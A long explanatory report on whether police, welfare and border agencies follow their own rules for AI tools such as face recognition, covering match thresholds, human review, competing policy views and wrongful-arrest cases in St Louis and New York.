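# Do public agencies keep their own rules for using AI? Police, welfare and border agencies under operational pressure

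## Which rules agencies set for themselves, and what puts them under pressure

Police forces, welfare offices and border agencies use software to help choose whom to investigate, stop or question. A program may compare a face on a CCTV still with millions of custody photographs, rank benefit claims by how likely they are to contain an error, or log where a car has been. The body that uses such a tool is its deployer, as distinct from the company that built it. The New York Police Department (NYPD), for instance, deploys face recognition software that it buys from Idemia and another supplier.

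Agencies often set conditions on their own use of these tools. One common condition is that a face match counts only as a lead, which can justify further enquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a decision. Another is that a person must check every result before anyone acts on it. Such a condition is a self-imposed rule if the agency wrote it and could change it, even if a law required the agency to publish some policy. Following these rules can reduce how much an agency gets done, and the same agency can rewrite them. For example, an officer who must find more evidence before an arrest may make fewer arrests that week.

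### How the tools work

Police use face recognition in three ways. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a database of faces after an event. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist, the set of faces the system looks for. Officers can also photograph a person on the spot with a phone app to check who they are.

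A retrospective search follows a fixed series of steps, and most self-imposed rules apply to a particular step. The steps below come from the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), except for the account of scoring, which comes from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

1. An investigator who has an image of an unknown person sends it, with a case number, to the department's trained face recognition staff.
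2. One of them confirms that the purpose is a permitted one and picks the image to search with, known as the probe. Staff may crop, rotate or brighten it.
3. The software turns the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of the stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. The software returns a list of the closest faces, the candidate list.
5. A specialist compares each candidate with the probe by eye, feature by feature: ears, hairline, scars, tattoos. Colleagues review the choice and a supervisor approves or rejects it.
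6. The investigator receives any approved candidate as a lead and must find other evidence before making an arrest.

British forces follow a shorter version. They run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system, a trained operator checks the results, then an investigating officer checks them again. In live use the comparison is the same, with the software looking for faces that reach what the High Court (2026), in a case about London's police, called a "pre-set score", but officers nearby must decide what to do before the person walks away.

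That pre-set score, called the similarity threshold, is the score two faces must reach before the system reports a possible match. Without a threshold, a search of a large database always returns somebody, because some stored face is always the nearest. Two photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of two different people, but a blurred picture of the right man can score lower than a sharp picture of a man who resembles him. Raising the threshold therefore removes true matches as well as false ones, and the deployer has to choose between more false matches and more missed ones.

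The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among roughly 180,000 stored images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

| Threshold | Wrong person returned, when the right one is not in the database | Right person found, when in the database |
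|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match in the test but also lost about seven in every hundred true matches. The test photographs were mostly clear, so the loss on poor CCTV stills could well be larger. At 0.80 the software wrongly returned a candidate in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women, so the choice of threshold affects who bears the mistakes as well as how many there are. Scores from different products are not comparable, so 0.64 on one system may be stricter than 0.80 on another.

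A welfare risk score works similarly. A model uses facts about a claimant or a claim (household, income, past corrections) to score the likelihood of error or fraud. The office sends the highest-scoring cases to investigators, or holds up payment until someone has checked them. This score also has a cut-off, and lowering it catches more wrongful claims but subjects more honest claimants to investigation or delay.

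Number-plate readers are cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record each plate as text, with the time and place. The system checks each plate against a list of vehicles police are looking for, and also stores sightings of all other vehicles. When many agencies pool their records in one network, an officer in one town can trace a car through places where the officer has no authority. The rules agencies set for themselves on these networks mostly cover who may search and for what reason.

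### Why agencies write the rules themselves

Agencies often write their own rules for AI because nobody else has. The UK has no primary legislation specific to face recognition, as POST notes. Police rely on their common law powers and on general data protection, human rights and equality law, and they fill in the detail with codes and policies. In its public factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office calls this framework "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand" and concedes that it limits how confidently forces can roll the technology out. Written rules therefore help the police too, since officers can rely on them if their use of the technology is challenged in court. After the Court of Appeal found in the *Bridges* case of 2020 that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two live trials, the College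 of Policing, the professional body for England and Wales, issued national guidance on when forces may use live systems and whom they may look for.

Parliament may eventually set some of these rules itself. Ministers promised a specific law, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. But the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), issued the same day, commits the government only to an intention to legislate. Until an Act passes, each force's own policy governs much of how it uses the technology.

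Agencies also set rules in response to criticism. The NYPD announced a face recognition policy early in 2020, while a police surveillance bill that council members first proposed in 2017 was still pending. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics oversight or toothless red tape*, critics replied that the policy ignored concerns they had already raised, and the mayor signed the bill later that year. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the department hoped to head off a stricter law.

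Trials also produce rules, because an agency usually needs approval to start one. The College of Policing requires every force to have a suitable policy for live facial recognition, and the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) covers a pilot in a single division. The force initially left missing people off its watchlists and deferred the question of including them to later assessments. Such conditions are harder to keep once the tool is in routine use than during a trial, when there are few deployments and senior officers are watching closely.

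### Four kinds of rule

Some rules limit what agencies may use AI for. NYPD staff may use face recognition only for "legitimate law enforcement purposes", defined as six uses: finding a suspect; finding a missing person, victim or witness; identifying the dead; identifying people who cannot identify themselves; checking the identity of an arrested person who has no valid identification; and countering an imminent threat. The department also limits searches to its own arrest and parole photographs, but three senior officials, including the Chief of Detectives, can together approve a wider search in a specific case for "an articulable reason". The same three decide on any use the policy did not foresee. For live systems, limits on the watchlist also restrict purpose.

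Threshold rules set numerical limits. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration officers who use live systems at UK ports, requires the authorising officer to confirm that the minimum threshold "will be above 0.64", a level at which the Home Office says testing had detected no bias. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) instead advises that, in most scenarios, false alerts should stay at or below one in every 1,000 people who pass the camera. It leaves a senior officer in each force to decide what is acceptable.

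A third group of rules requires human involvement before an agency acts on a tool's output. British Transport Police promise that officers will take no action "based only on an alert", and the NYPD orders staff to treat a possible match "as an investigative lead only". The two clauses set different requirements. Human review means that somebody looks at the tool's output before anyone acts on it, while corroboration means that somebody finds evidence that does not come from the tool, such as a phone record or a witness who has not seen the match.

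The difference matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without testing it. A reviewer who compares two faces is repeating the comparison the software has just made, and the faces will look alike because the software picked the closest lookalikes from a very large number of people. A caseworker who sees a high risk score is in much the same position, since almost any file contains something that seems odd to a reader who expects to find it. Corroboration is harder to fake but takes longer, so a busy unit has more reason to skip it.

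Finally, agencies set rules on logging and publication. A search request in New York "must include a case or complaint number", and under the Home Office's port rules the operator of the live system "must log all Alerts", including those that officers decided not to act on. The Home Office also tells its staff to announce deployments on its website beforehand. These rules don't directly restrict what staff do with the systems, but without them outsiders have little chance of finding out whether staff followed the other rules.

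### Three legal footings

An agency adopts a wholly voluntary rule by its own decision and can tighten or loosen it without asking a legislature. The NYPD's policy of early 2020 was one such rule. The Metropolitan Police in London reviews its live facial recognition documents every year, and the commissioner adopts the result.

In other cases, a law requires the agency to publish a policy but leaves the agency to write it. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, the POST Act, is the clearest case. As amended by the New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025), it requires the NYPD to post a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology, take public comments for 45 days and publish a final version within another 45 days. The policy must describe, among much else, the "rules, processes and guidelines issued by the department", but the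 law does not dictate what most of those rules should be. If the NYPD wants to use a tool for a purpose it has not disclosed, it must publish an addendum, so it can loosen its rules but must do so publicly. The council strengthened the Act after city investigators reported gaps in compliance. In the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025), the chair of its technology committee, Jennifer Gutiérrez, said that the NYPD "has made it clear they will not regulate themselves". One of the companion laws requires regular audits of the department's face recognition use.

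A rule is more secure when an agency accepts it to settle a lawsuit. The agency often negotiates the wording with the person who sued, and a court can enforce the rule for as long as the agreement runs. Such a rule is no longer purely self-imposed, since the agency cannot drop it alone. Detroit's police took on face recognition rules this way in 2024, when the city settled with Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested after a face search.

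### The pressures, and what can happen to a rule

Operational pressure is anything in daily work that makes a rule costly to follow. Five sources of it recur.

- Caseload shortens each check. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective face searches in 2024, by POST's count, and their own safeguards call for a person to examine the results every time.
- Demand for arrests makes corroboration look like delay and a high threshold look like lost suspects. When Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold on the national database, a change it later reversed, the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained, as Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net* reported.
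- Staff shortage hits the rules that need a second person, such as the NYPD's peer review.
- Savings targets count the hours that a tool frees, and every manual check uses some of them up. The Home Office expects AI to free six million police hours a year.
- A new political priority can change what the agency wants the tool for. The US Department of Homeland Security gave immigration agents a face recognition app after a presidential order to step up enforcement, and it dropped its department-wide limits on the technology, according to Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), a campaign site's account.

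A rule under pressure can be kept, tightened, loosened, ignored or bypassed. It is kept if staff still follow it when doing so has significant drawbacks. It is tightened if the agency formally changes it to allow less, and loosened if the agency formally changes or withdraws it to allow more. It is ignored if it stays on paper but staff do not follow it. It is bypassed if the agency gets the forbidden result through another body that the rule does not bind.

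An agency can loosen one rule in a document and leave another unchanged. The first version of the Home Office's port rules, *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025), limited watchlists to people under a deportation order. Four months later the Home Office loosened this rule by adding people charged with immigration crimes and people wanted on a court warrant for an immigration offence, a change anyone can see by comparing the two versions. Both versions set the threshold at "above 0.64", but checking whether officers at the ports kept to it would require the logs. It is even harder to trace cases where officers bypass a rule by having another agency run the search, because that agency may hold the record.

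## Three views on whether agencies can hold themselves to their own rules

Almost nobody in this debate defends arresting someone on a face match alone, or refusing a benefit because of a risk score. People disagree about what makes an officer or a caseworker follow the rule when doing so means losing an arrest or falling further behind. Police chiefs have mostly answered that a professional service can write sound rules and keep them. Civil liberties groups answer that agencies abandon such rules as soon as following them means giving something up, so the law should forbid the tool or tightly restrict it. Regulators and many researchers think that agencies follow rules when somebody outside the agency can inspect the records and penalise a breach. The fullest exchange between these camps concerns British police, who began public trials of live facial recognition in 2016.

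### Agencies can bind themselves

Two senior officers made the case for police forces writing their own rules at a December 2023 hearing of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, transcribed in *Live facial recognition* (2023). They were Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence and the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead on face recognition, and Mark Travis, temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police. Chiswick agreed that no law specifically authorised the technology, and said the Met had based its own policy and operating procedures on its general powers.

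Their first argument was that the people who do the work know which conditions suit it. South Wales Police mostly used the cameras at large events, such as concerts and matches at Cardiff's stadium, and required an assistant chief constable to approve each deployment. The Met used them on busy streets and let a superintendent decide, because officers of that rank already authorise other kinds of surveillance. Each force drew its watchlists from categories of people that fitted the local threat. UK ministers took the same line in March 2024. Their *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter* called the police "clearly the best placed to determine the composition of their watchlists" and rejected a proposal for statutory criteria.

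The second argument was speed. Travis told the peers that police welcomed "agile guidance" that could keep pace with technology and with criminals. The Met was by then on its third version of the matching software, and Chiswick said false alerts had gone "right down". A strict limit written to guard against a bad algorithm may protect nobody once a better one arrives, while still preventing arrests. On this reasoning, an agency that loosens a rule may be acting on what it has learned. It can also tighten a rule without waiting for Parliament. After the *Bridges* judgment of August 2020, the College of Policing took 19 months to issue national guidance, which its *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022) presented as setting "consistent standards" for all forces. That was not quick, but Parliament has still not legislated six years after the judgment.

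Defenders also argue that publishing a self-imposed rule gives it legal force. European human rights law allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The government interprets *Bridges* to mean that a force's published policies count as law for this purpose, so detailed rules need not appear in a statute. Anyone whom a force scans can then rely on those policies against it in court. Chiswick added that both forces published figures for every deployment.

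The hearing also exposed a weakness in rules whose terms an agency defines for itself. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, pointed to the Met's official statement that its watchlists held only people wanted for serious crimes, and asked how that was consistent with a list of 9,700 images for one deployment at Oxford Circus. Chiswick replied that seriousness depends on the place, and that for a shop on Oxford Street, prolific shoplifting and threats to staff are "also serious criminality". A police officer would see this as applying local knowledge, while a critic would say that the force can hardly break the rule because it decides what "serious" means.

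Publication, too, helps only people who can understand what the police publish. The Home Office conceded in a December 2025 consultation paper that a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and several local policies to understand why cameras were scanning the high street.

Rules are also easier to keep in a small trial than in routine use. Travis said his force had used the tactic 14 times in a year, with 20 trained operators and a senior officer approving each use. By the time of the consultation, ten forces in England and Wales had used live systems, and the government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans.

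The government also changed its position because of scale. For years ministers maintained that the existing framework was "comprehensive". In July 2025 the then home secretary, Yvette Cooper, told the Lords committee that the government was drawing up a new one, which Computer Weekly reported as a shift in policy. In its consultation paper, the government tied the change to plans to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", for which it said both the public and the police needed clearer rules. Ministers did not say that forces had broken their own rules, so their change of mind shows only that they thought self-imposed rules too weak a basis for expansion, not whether such rules work. When the Home Office announced its plan for a statute and a watchdog in November 2026, Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, welcomed the clearer framework, as did two former senior officers.

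### Only a ban or a strict statute will do

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants governments to ban all police use of face recognition. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the EFF, Guariglia (2025) draws on a Washington Post investigation to argue that police describe a match as only a lead, but officers "routinely ignore protocol" and arrest the most likely match. He concludes that police "cannot be trusted" with the technology.

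The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Robert Williams in his case against Detroit, argues in more detail against one rule, the warning that a match is only a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, for example, calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, replied that "boilerplate warnings have proven ineffective", citing wrongful arrests in departments that had issued them. Some officers disregard the warning. Others obey it by taking a further step that adds no independent evidence, such as showing a witness the face that the software picked because it resembled the suspect. Stricter obedience would not fix this second problem, because the warning's wording lets officers decide what counts as further investigation. Wessler therefore called for "strong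 bans" like those that more than 20 American jurisdictions, including Boston and San Francisco, had adopted.

Wessler acknowledged the limits of this reasoning. He listed possible causes, including trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases quickly and a lack of consequences for officers, and wrote that "we don't know" which of them is to blame. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a lack of consequences, for instance, an outside body that imposes some might be enough without a ban. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because a wrongful arrest brings a broken rule to light, while an officer who checks an alibi and drops the lead leaves no case for campaigners to find. The known failures therefore show that the warnings do not always work, but not how often they fail.

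British campaign groups criticise permissive policies as well as breaches of them. The privacy campaign Big Brother Watch argued in its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* that police forces had used gaps in the law to adopt broad and differing policies, and that trials tend to become permanent. Its example was the fixed cameras in Croydon, which the Met installed as a pilot and which appeared likely to stay. The group wants Parliament to prohibit live facial recognition and to make any law on other kinds "restrictive by default", so that police may use the technology only where the statute allows it. It noted that Britain already has specific legislation for DNA and fingerprints. The human rights organisation Liberty (2026) complained of children on watchlists and bias in the system, and asked for a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

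That Act bans police from using live recognition in public places except for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must still approve the use, within 24 hours if the case is urgent. Unlike a British force's policy, the Act does not leave the police to decide what the cameras may be used for or whether a given deployment qualifies. Some of those who want a statute would extend it well beyond the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked that the law cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local councils, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits. The government first proposed to cover only law enforcement bodies, but in its Home Office response of November 2026 it promised a framework for "other public bodies" too.

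Ministers and police reply that a ban would sacrifice real results. The Met credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, but that figure measures how useful the cameras are, not whether officers keep the rules. Campaigners' objection in principle would stand even if every force followed its policy. EFF opposes police face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not", and Big Brother Watch holds that scanning people who are not suspected of anything is disproportionate in itself. Evidence about rule-keeping is relevant only to the campaigners' other claim, that safeguards fail in practice.

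### Ben Green on human review

Academic work on human review contains the most developed version of the claim that safeguards mainly serve to make a tool acceptable. Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some, such as the EU's data protection regulation, restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions, require that officials keep their discretion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that they all rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing.

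He first argued that the assumption is mostly false. Research on people working with algorithms suggests that they accept bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He then argued that if the reviewer cannot catch the errors, a policy that relies on the reviewer gives a "false sense of security", and officials adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to justify. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a model that often flags honest claimants. Without a reviewer, the office would have to defend the model's accuracy. With one, it can reply that the model only advises and a caseworker decides. When an honest family loses its income, the caseworker who approved the flag takes the blame instead of the supplier or the managers who chose the model.

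Operational pressure makes this worse. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, according to a summary by the Ford School (2025), his department at Michigan. An agency can adopt a review requirement at little expense unless it gives reviewers enough time to disagree with the machine.

An exchange between the Lords committee and the government illustrates Green's objection. The committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, complained at the hearing that "human in the loop" had become "a bit of a mantra". The committee then asked the Home Office to collect and publish feedback from operators, to make sure that officers were making the decisions. Ministers replied that the government "does not see the need to ensure that this happens in practice", because the software only suggests matches and only an officer can stop or arrest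 anyone. They added that the data protection regulator would be the right body to consider the matter. The government's answer establishes that an officer is always present, but Green questions whether the officer's judgement adds anything, and nobody can settle that without looking at what officers do with alerts.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. The agency must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public must then be able to examine that justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency adopts the tool. That body can refuse, and Green himself supports banning police face recognition. He shares the campaigners' suspicion of safeguards, but his general solution is an outside check before the tool is used.

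The most direct reply comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers in Germany. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they read the same research as mixed, pointing to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors and to designs that help. In one design, the software offers a short set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set holds a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this produces better decisions than letting the person pick any answer.

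They then set out four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce risk:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome. A button that does nothing, or an objection that managers ignore by default, does not count.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the system and the case to see that something is wrong and what to do about it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can decide freely and stay attentive, which dull or exhausting work may prevent.
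- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to prevent the harm.

Each condition can fail under pressure. A caseworker with five minutes per file lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake. A detective whose sergeant wants an arrest by Friday may know that the evidence is weak and still have the wrong intention. An officer who can reject a match, but must write a long explanation each time, has less power than the policy implies.

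Sterz and colleagues also argue that a reviewer is effective exactly when he or she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. So a well-meaning reviewer whom the job makes ineffective is not morally responsible, which supports Green's complaint about shifting blame to frontline staff. Their reply therefore narrows his argument more than it refutes it. Human review can work if the agency pays for the conditions that make it effective. In a discussion at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Johann Laux, a researcher on AI oversight, described people as sometimes "the last line of defense" in a system for managing risk. On that view, an agency that relies on the reviewer alone has no earlier safeguards.

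### Rules hold when outsiders can look and can punish

Britain's surveillance regulators have long argued for a position between police discretion and prohibition. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Facing the camera* (2020) described a need for rules that "inform, constrain and hold to account" the police's overt use of new surveillance tools. William Webster, who now holds the successor post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that oversight "must include powers associated with audit, inspection and compliance". He accepts that police should have the technology, but at recent deployments he saw forces work differently from one another even though they all follow the same national guidance.

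The argument is that rules depend on outsiders being able both to see the search logs and to act on them. Staff can break a rule at no risk if nobody outside can see the logs, however heavy the penalty. If outsiders can see the logs but can do nothing about them, the agency may prefer some embarrassment to complying. On this view, an identically worded rule will hold in one agency and fail in another, depending on who can check. The view also explains why disputes about logging and publication, which seem like paperwork, meet such resistance.

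Data protection authorities work on this premise, as do the inspectors general who audit American government departments. New York's council acted on it when it tightened the POST Act. Chiswick herself asked for similar oversight, telling the peers "I want to be overseen by a body with teeth" so that she could prove how her force operated. A credible inspector helps an honest force, because the force's own assurances persuade few people who do not already trust it.

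The same hearing showed a problem with leaving transparency to the agency. Lord Filkin asked whether the two forces had completed the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary public register of the algorithms that official bodies use. Travis answered that his force met and exceeded the standard's criteria. When pressed, both officers acknowledged that neither force had registered. They then offered to do so, and Chiswick promised to raise it with her national board that week.

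Supporters of outside checks disagree about when they should happen. Gikay (2026), a researcher at Brunel University, proposed adding independent approval to the police's internal sign-off for the most sensitive deployments, along with a body that sets and enforces standards and a single place for complaints. As in Green's scheme, the approval would come before any harm occurs. The Scottish government has gone further and, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), intends to ensure that police use is lawful before any deployment begins. Audits happen afterwards, so they take less of officers' time but cannot help the first person harmed by a breach.

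Work on automated decisions in welfare and other public services points to a mixture of controls. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), a discussion on an Australian public law blog, reports that court challenges to automated government decisions have had uneven success. The book therefore proposes combining legal controls with managerial ones and with political scrutiny by parliamentary committees, ombudsmen, auditors and information commissioners.

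Objections come from both sides. Travis accepted scrutiny as long as the various bodies did not give forces conflicting instructions, a reasonable worry given that Webster himself calls the regulatory landscape "cluttered". Suppliers resist opening their software. Paul Roberts of NEC, which makes the system both forces used, compared its training data to a fried chicken chain's secret recipe, though he agreed to consider independent inspection. Yeung proposed that an agency examine the software in confidence, as already happens in the oversight of covert policing. Big Brother Watch raised a harder problem. The UK already has an outside regulator with legal powers over police data, the Information Commissioner, and the group calls its enforcement so far "ineffective". If that is right, a regulator also needs the staff and the will to use its powers. Webster asked whether the planned watchdog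 would have both, and the government has not announced its budget.

### Questions that evidence could answer

The three camps expect different things to happen, and records can show who is right on at least seven points.

1. Do officers find independent evidence before they arrest someone whom a face search has picked out? The police position requires that they usually do, including on busy days. The ACLU expects the warning to make little difference.
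2. When a force loosens a rule, what came first: a test showing that the rule was no longer needed, or complaints that it was costing results? Only the first order of events supports the claim that loosening is learning.
3. When a rule forbids a search, do officers get the result from another agency? If they often do, even a strict local ban will achieve less than its supporters hope.
4. Do a border agency's limits outlast a change in political priorities? Nobody doubts that an agency can keep rules that its political masters like.
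5. Do reviewers in welfare offices catch the tool's mistakes, and do they catch fewer as caseloads grow? A low rate of disagreement is not enough to convict them, since a reviewer should seldom overrule an accurate tool. What counts is how they treat the cases that the tool got wrong.
6. After a court ruling, a settlement or a regulator's intervention, do staff follow the rule more closely than before? If they do not, the case for outside enforcement loses its main support and the case for prohibition grows.
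7. Across a whole government, what share of agencies can show that they keep their own rules? Scandals reveal failures and press releases reveal successes, so only a count that covers the quiet cases can say which is typical.

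## Do police treat a face match only as a lead?

The most common rule on police face searches is that a match is only a lead. Under the previous policy of the New York City Police Department (NYPD), a face search "does not by itself establish" probable cause, the amount of evidence American police need for an arrest. The NYPD kept that principle when it last revised the policy, in February 2026.

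The rule exists partly for a mathematical reason. How far to trust a match depends on how likely it was that the culprit's photograph was in the database, and police seldom know that. In the National Physical Laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.80, 99% of searches found the right person when the photograph was stored, and 2.7% returned a wrong one when it was not. If police run 1,000 searches at those rates and half the culprits are in the database, they get 495 right names and about 14 wrong ones, so roughly one name in 37 is wrong. If only a tenth of the culprits are in the database, the same software with the same accuracy gives them 99 right names and about 24 wrong ones, so about one name in five is wrong.

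### What reporters found in 23 police departments

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), which Guariglia drew on for the EFF, is the widest test of whether American police follow the rule. Reporters searched contracts, press coverage and public records for departments that use face recognition, and identified 75. Forty of them shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest. The records from 17 of those were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. In 15 of the remaining 23 departments, spread over 12 states, police had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

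Fifteen of the 23 departments with usable records (65%) had made such an arrest, but nobody knows how many of the other 52 had. The share across all 75 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 52 had, to 89%, if all of them had.

| Departments counted | Number | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with usable records | 23 | 65% | 65% |
| Those that shared any records | 40 | 38% | 80% |
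| All those identified | 75 | 20% | 89% |

The 75 departments are a small share of those that use face recognition. Clearview AI, which sells the technology to police, has told potential investors that 3,100 American departments use its tools.

The 65% is also a share of departments, and a department needed only one such arrest to be counted. If officers everywhere skipped corroboration in, say, one of every 20 face recognition arrests, a department with three face recognition arrests on file would have a 14% chance of showing at least one breach, and a department with 50 would have a 92% chance. The Post's result is therefore compatible with officers in busy departments following the rule most of the time or hardly at all. The records covered only cases that ended in arrest, so they leave out every lead that officers checked and dropped.

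The investigation does show that breaches are common enough to turn up in most departments whose files a reporter can read. Instead of corroborating a match, some officers compared the two photographs themselves and decided that they showed the same man. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In Florence, Kentucky, police made four arrests without independent evidence. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open when the Post published. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." As the guilty plea shows, an arrest that breaks the rule may still be of the right person. But the officer cannot tell at the moment of arrest whether the match is right, and the rule protects the people who would otherwise be arrested when it is wrong.

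### Christopher Gatlin in St Louis

One of the Post's cases shows that detectives can take several steps after a match and still have no independent evidence. In December 2020 two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform outside St Louis and left him with a brain injury. Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, studied grainy video, asked at homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly, without success. Months later he ran a still from the video through a face recognition program.

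The city's policy described results as "nonscientific" and told officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision. The program's user manual called for a high-quality image, but the man in Shute's still image wore a hood and a surgical mask. The program searched more than 250,000 mug shots from the region and returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the scene. Brooke Lima, the public defender who later represented him, called the program "a search engine that is determined to give you a result".

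In August 2021 detectives showed Feldman six photographs, including Gatlin's. Feldman told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then became unsure which of the two it was. A second detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle directed him to circle the photograph and sign it.

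That signature was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. In it they wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" but did not say how. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off his ankle monitor while on conditional release. The body-camera video of the identification came to light months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it under questioning. In February 2024 Judge Brian May watched the video and excluded the identification, saying the detective had been "over zealous". Lima asked Shute in court whether he considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

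The detectives were clearly under operational pressure. The crime was serious, the case was eight months old, and the search gave them their first named suspect. They followed the policy's wording by getting a witness statement after the match and before the arrest. But they obtained it by showing an injured man a face that a computer had picked because it resembled the attacker, and then steering him towards it.

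### Trevis Williams in New York

New York has a longer policy than St Louis, with specialists, peer review and a supervisor's approval, but police there still arrested the wrong man, Trevis Williams, after a face search. Williams (a different man from Robert Williams of Detroit) is a client of the Legal Aid Society, the city's main public defender. The sequence below comes from press reports and the Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the police inspector general to investigate.

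1. A woman reported an act of public lewdness in Manhattan. The department's Facial Identification Section, the unit of trained specialists, searched for the man and found no match.
2. Hours later a unit in the Intelligence Division, a separate part of the force, produced a match to Williams.
3. Police put his photograph in an array, a set of pictures shown to a witness. As Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) recounts, the woman picked him.
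4. Officers arrested him in April 2025. He told CBS New York that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2.
5. He spent two days in custody. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, his lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case ended in dismissal.

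A department that requires trained specialists to examine each search gains little if a detective can turn to another unit when the specialists find nobody. A second search also adds another chance of a wrong name, and the negative result from the first should have made police more cautious about the match. The photo array was then the only remaining check, although the height difference alone was reason to doubt the match. In a press release the day after its letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) called the array suggestive and faulted the Intelligence Division unit for poor documentation. Legal Aid represents Williams and wants tighter limits on the technology, so this is one side's account, but the inspector general later reproduced the letter in an official report.

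Elsewhere, police have skipped even the photo array. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made several wrongful arrests after treating candidate results as probable cause, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). At most one person on a candidate list can be the culprit, and officers who treat a name on the list as grounds for arrest skip both the specialist's comparison and the detective's investigation.

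### Why a witness's choice adds so little

Detectives in both the Gatlin and Williams cases would say they had corroborated the match, because a witness picked the suspect. The main dispute is whether that counts as corroboration, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why it usually should not.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit's photograph 60% of the time when it is in the array. Now suppose the suspect is innocent, police found him through a tip, and he resembles the culprit no more than the other five men in the array do. If the witness still picks somebody 60% of the time, and is equally likely to pick any of the six, the witness will pick the suspect 10% of the time. A witness is therefore six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If detectives put the chance of guilt at 50% before the array, they can put it at 86% after the witness picks the suspect.

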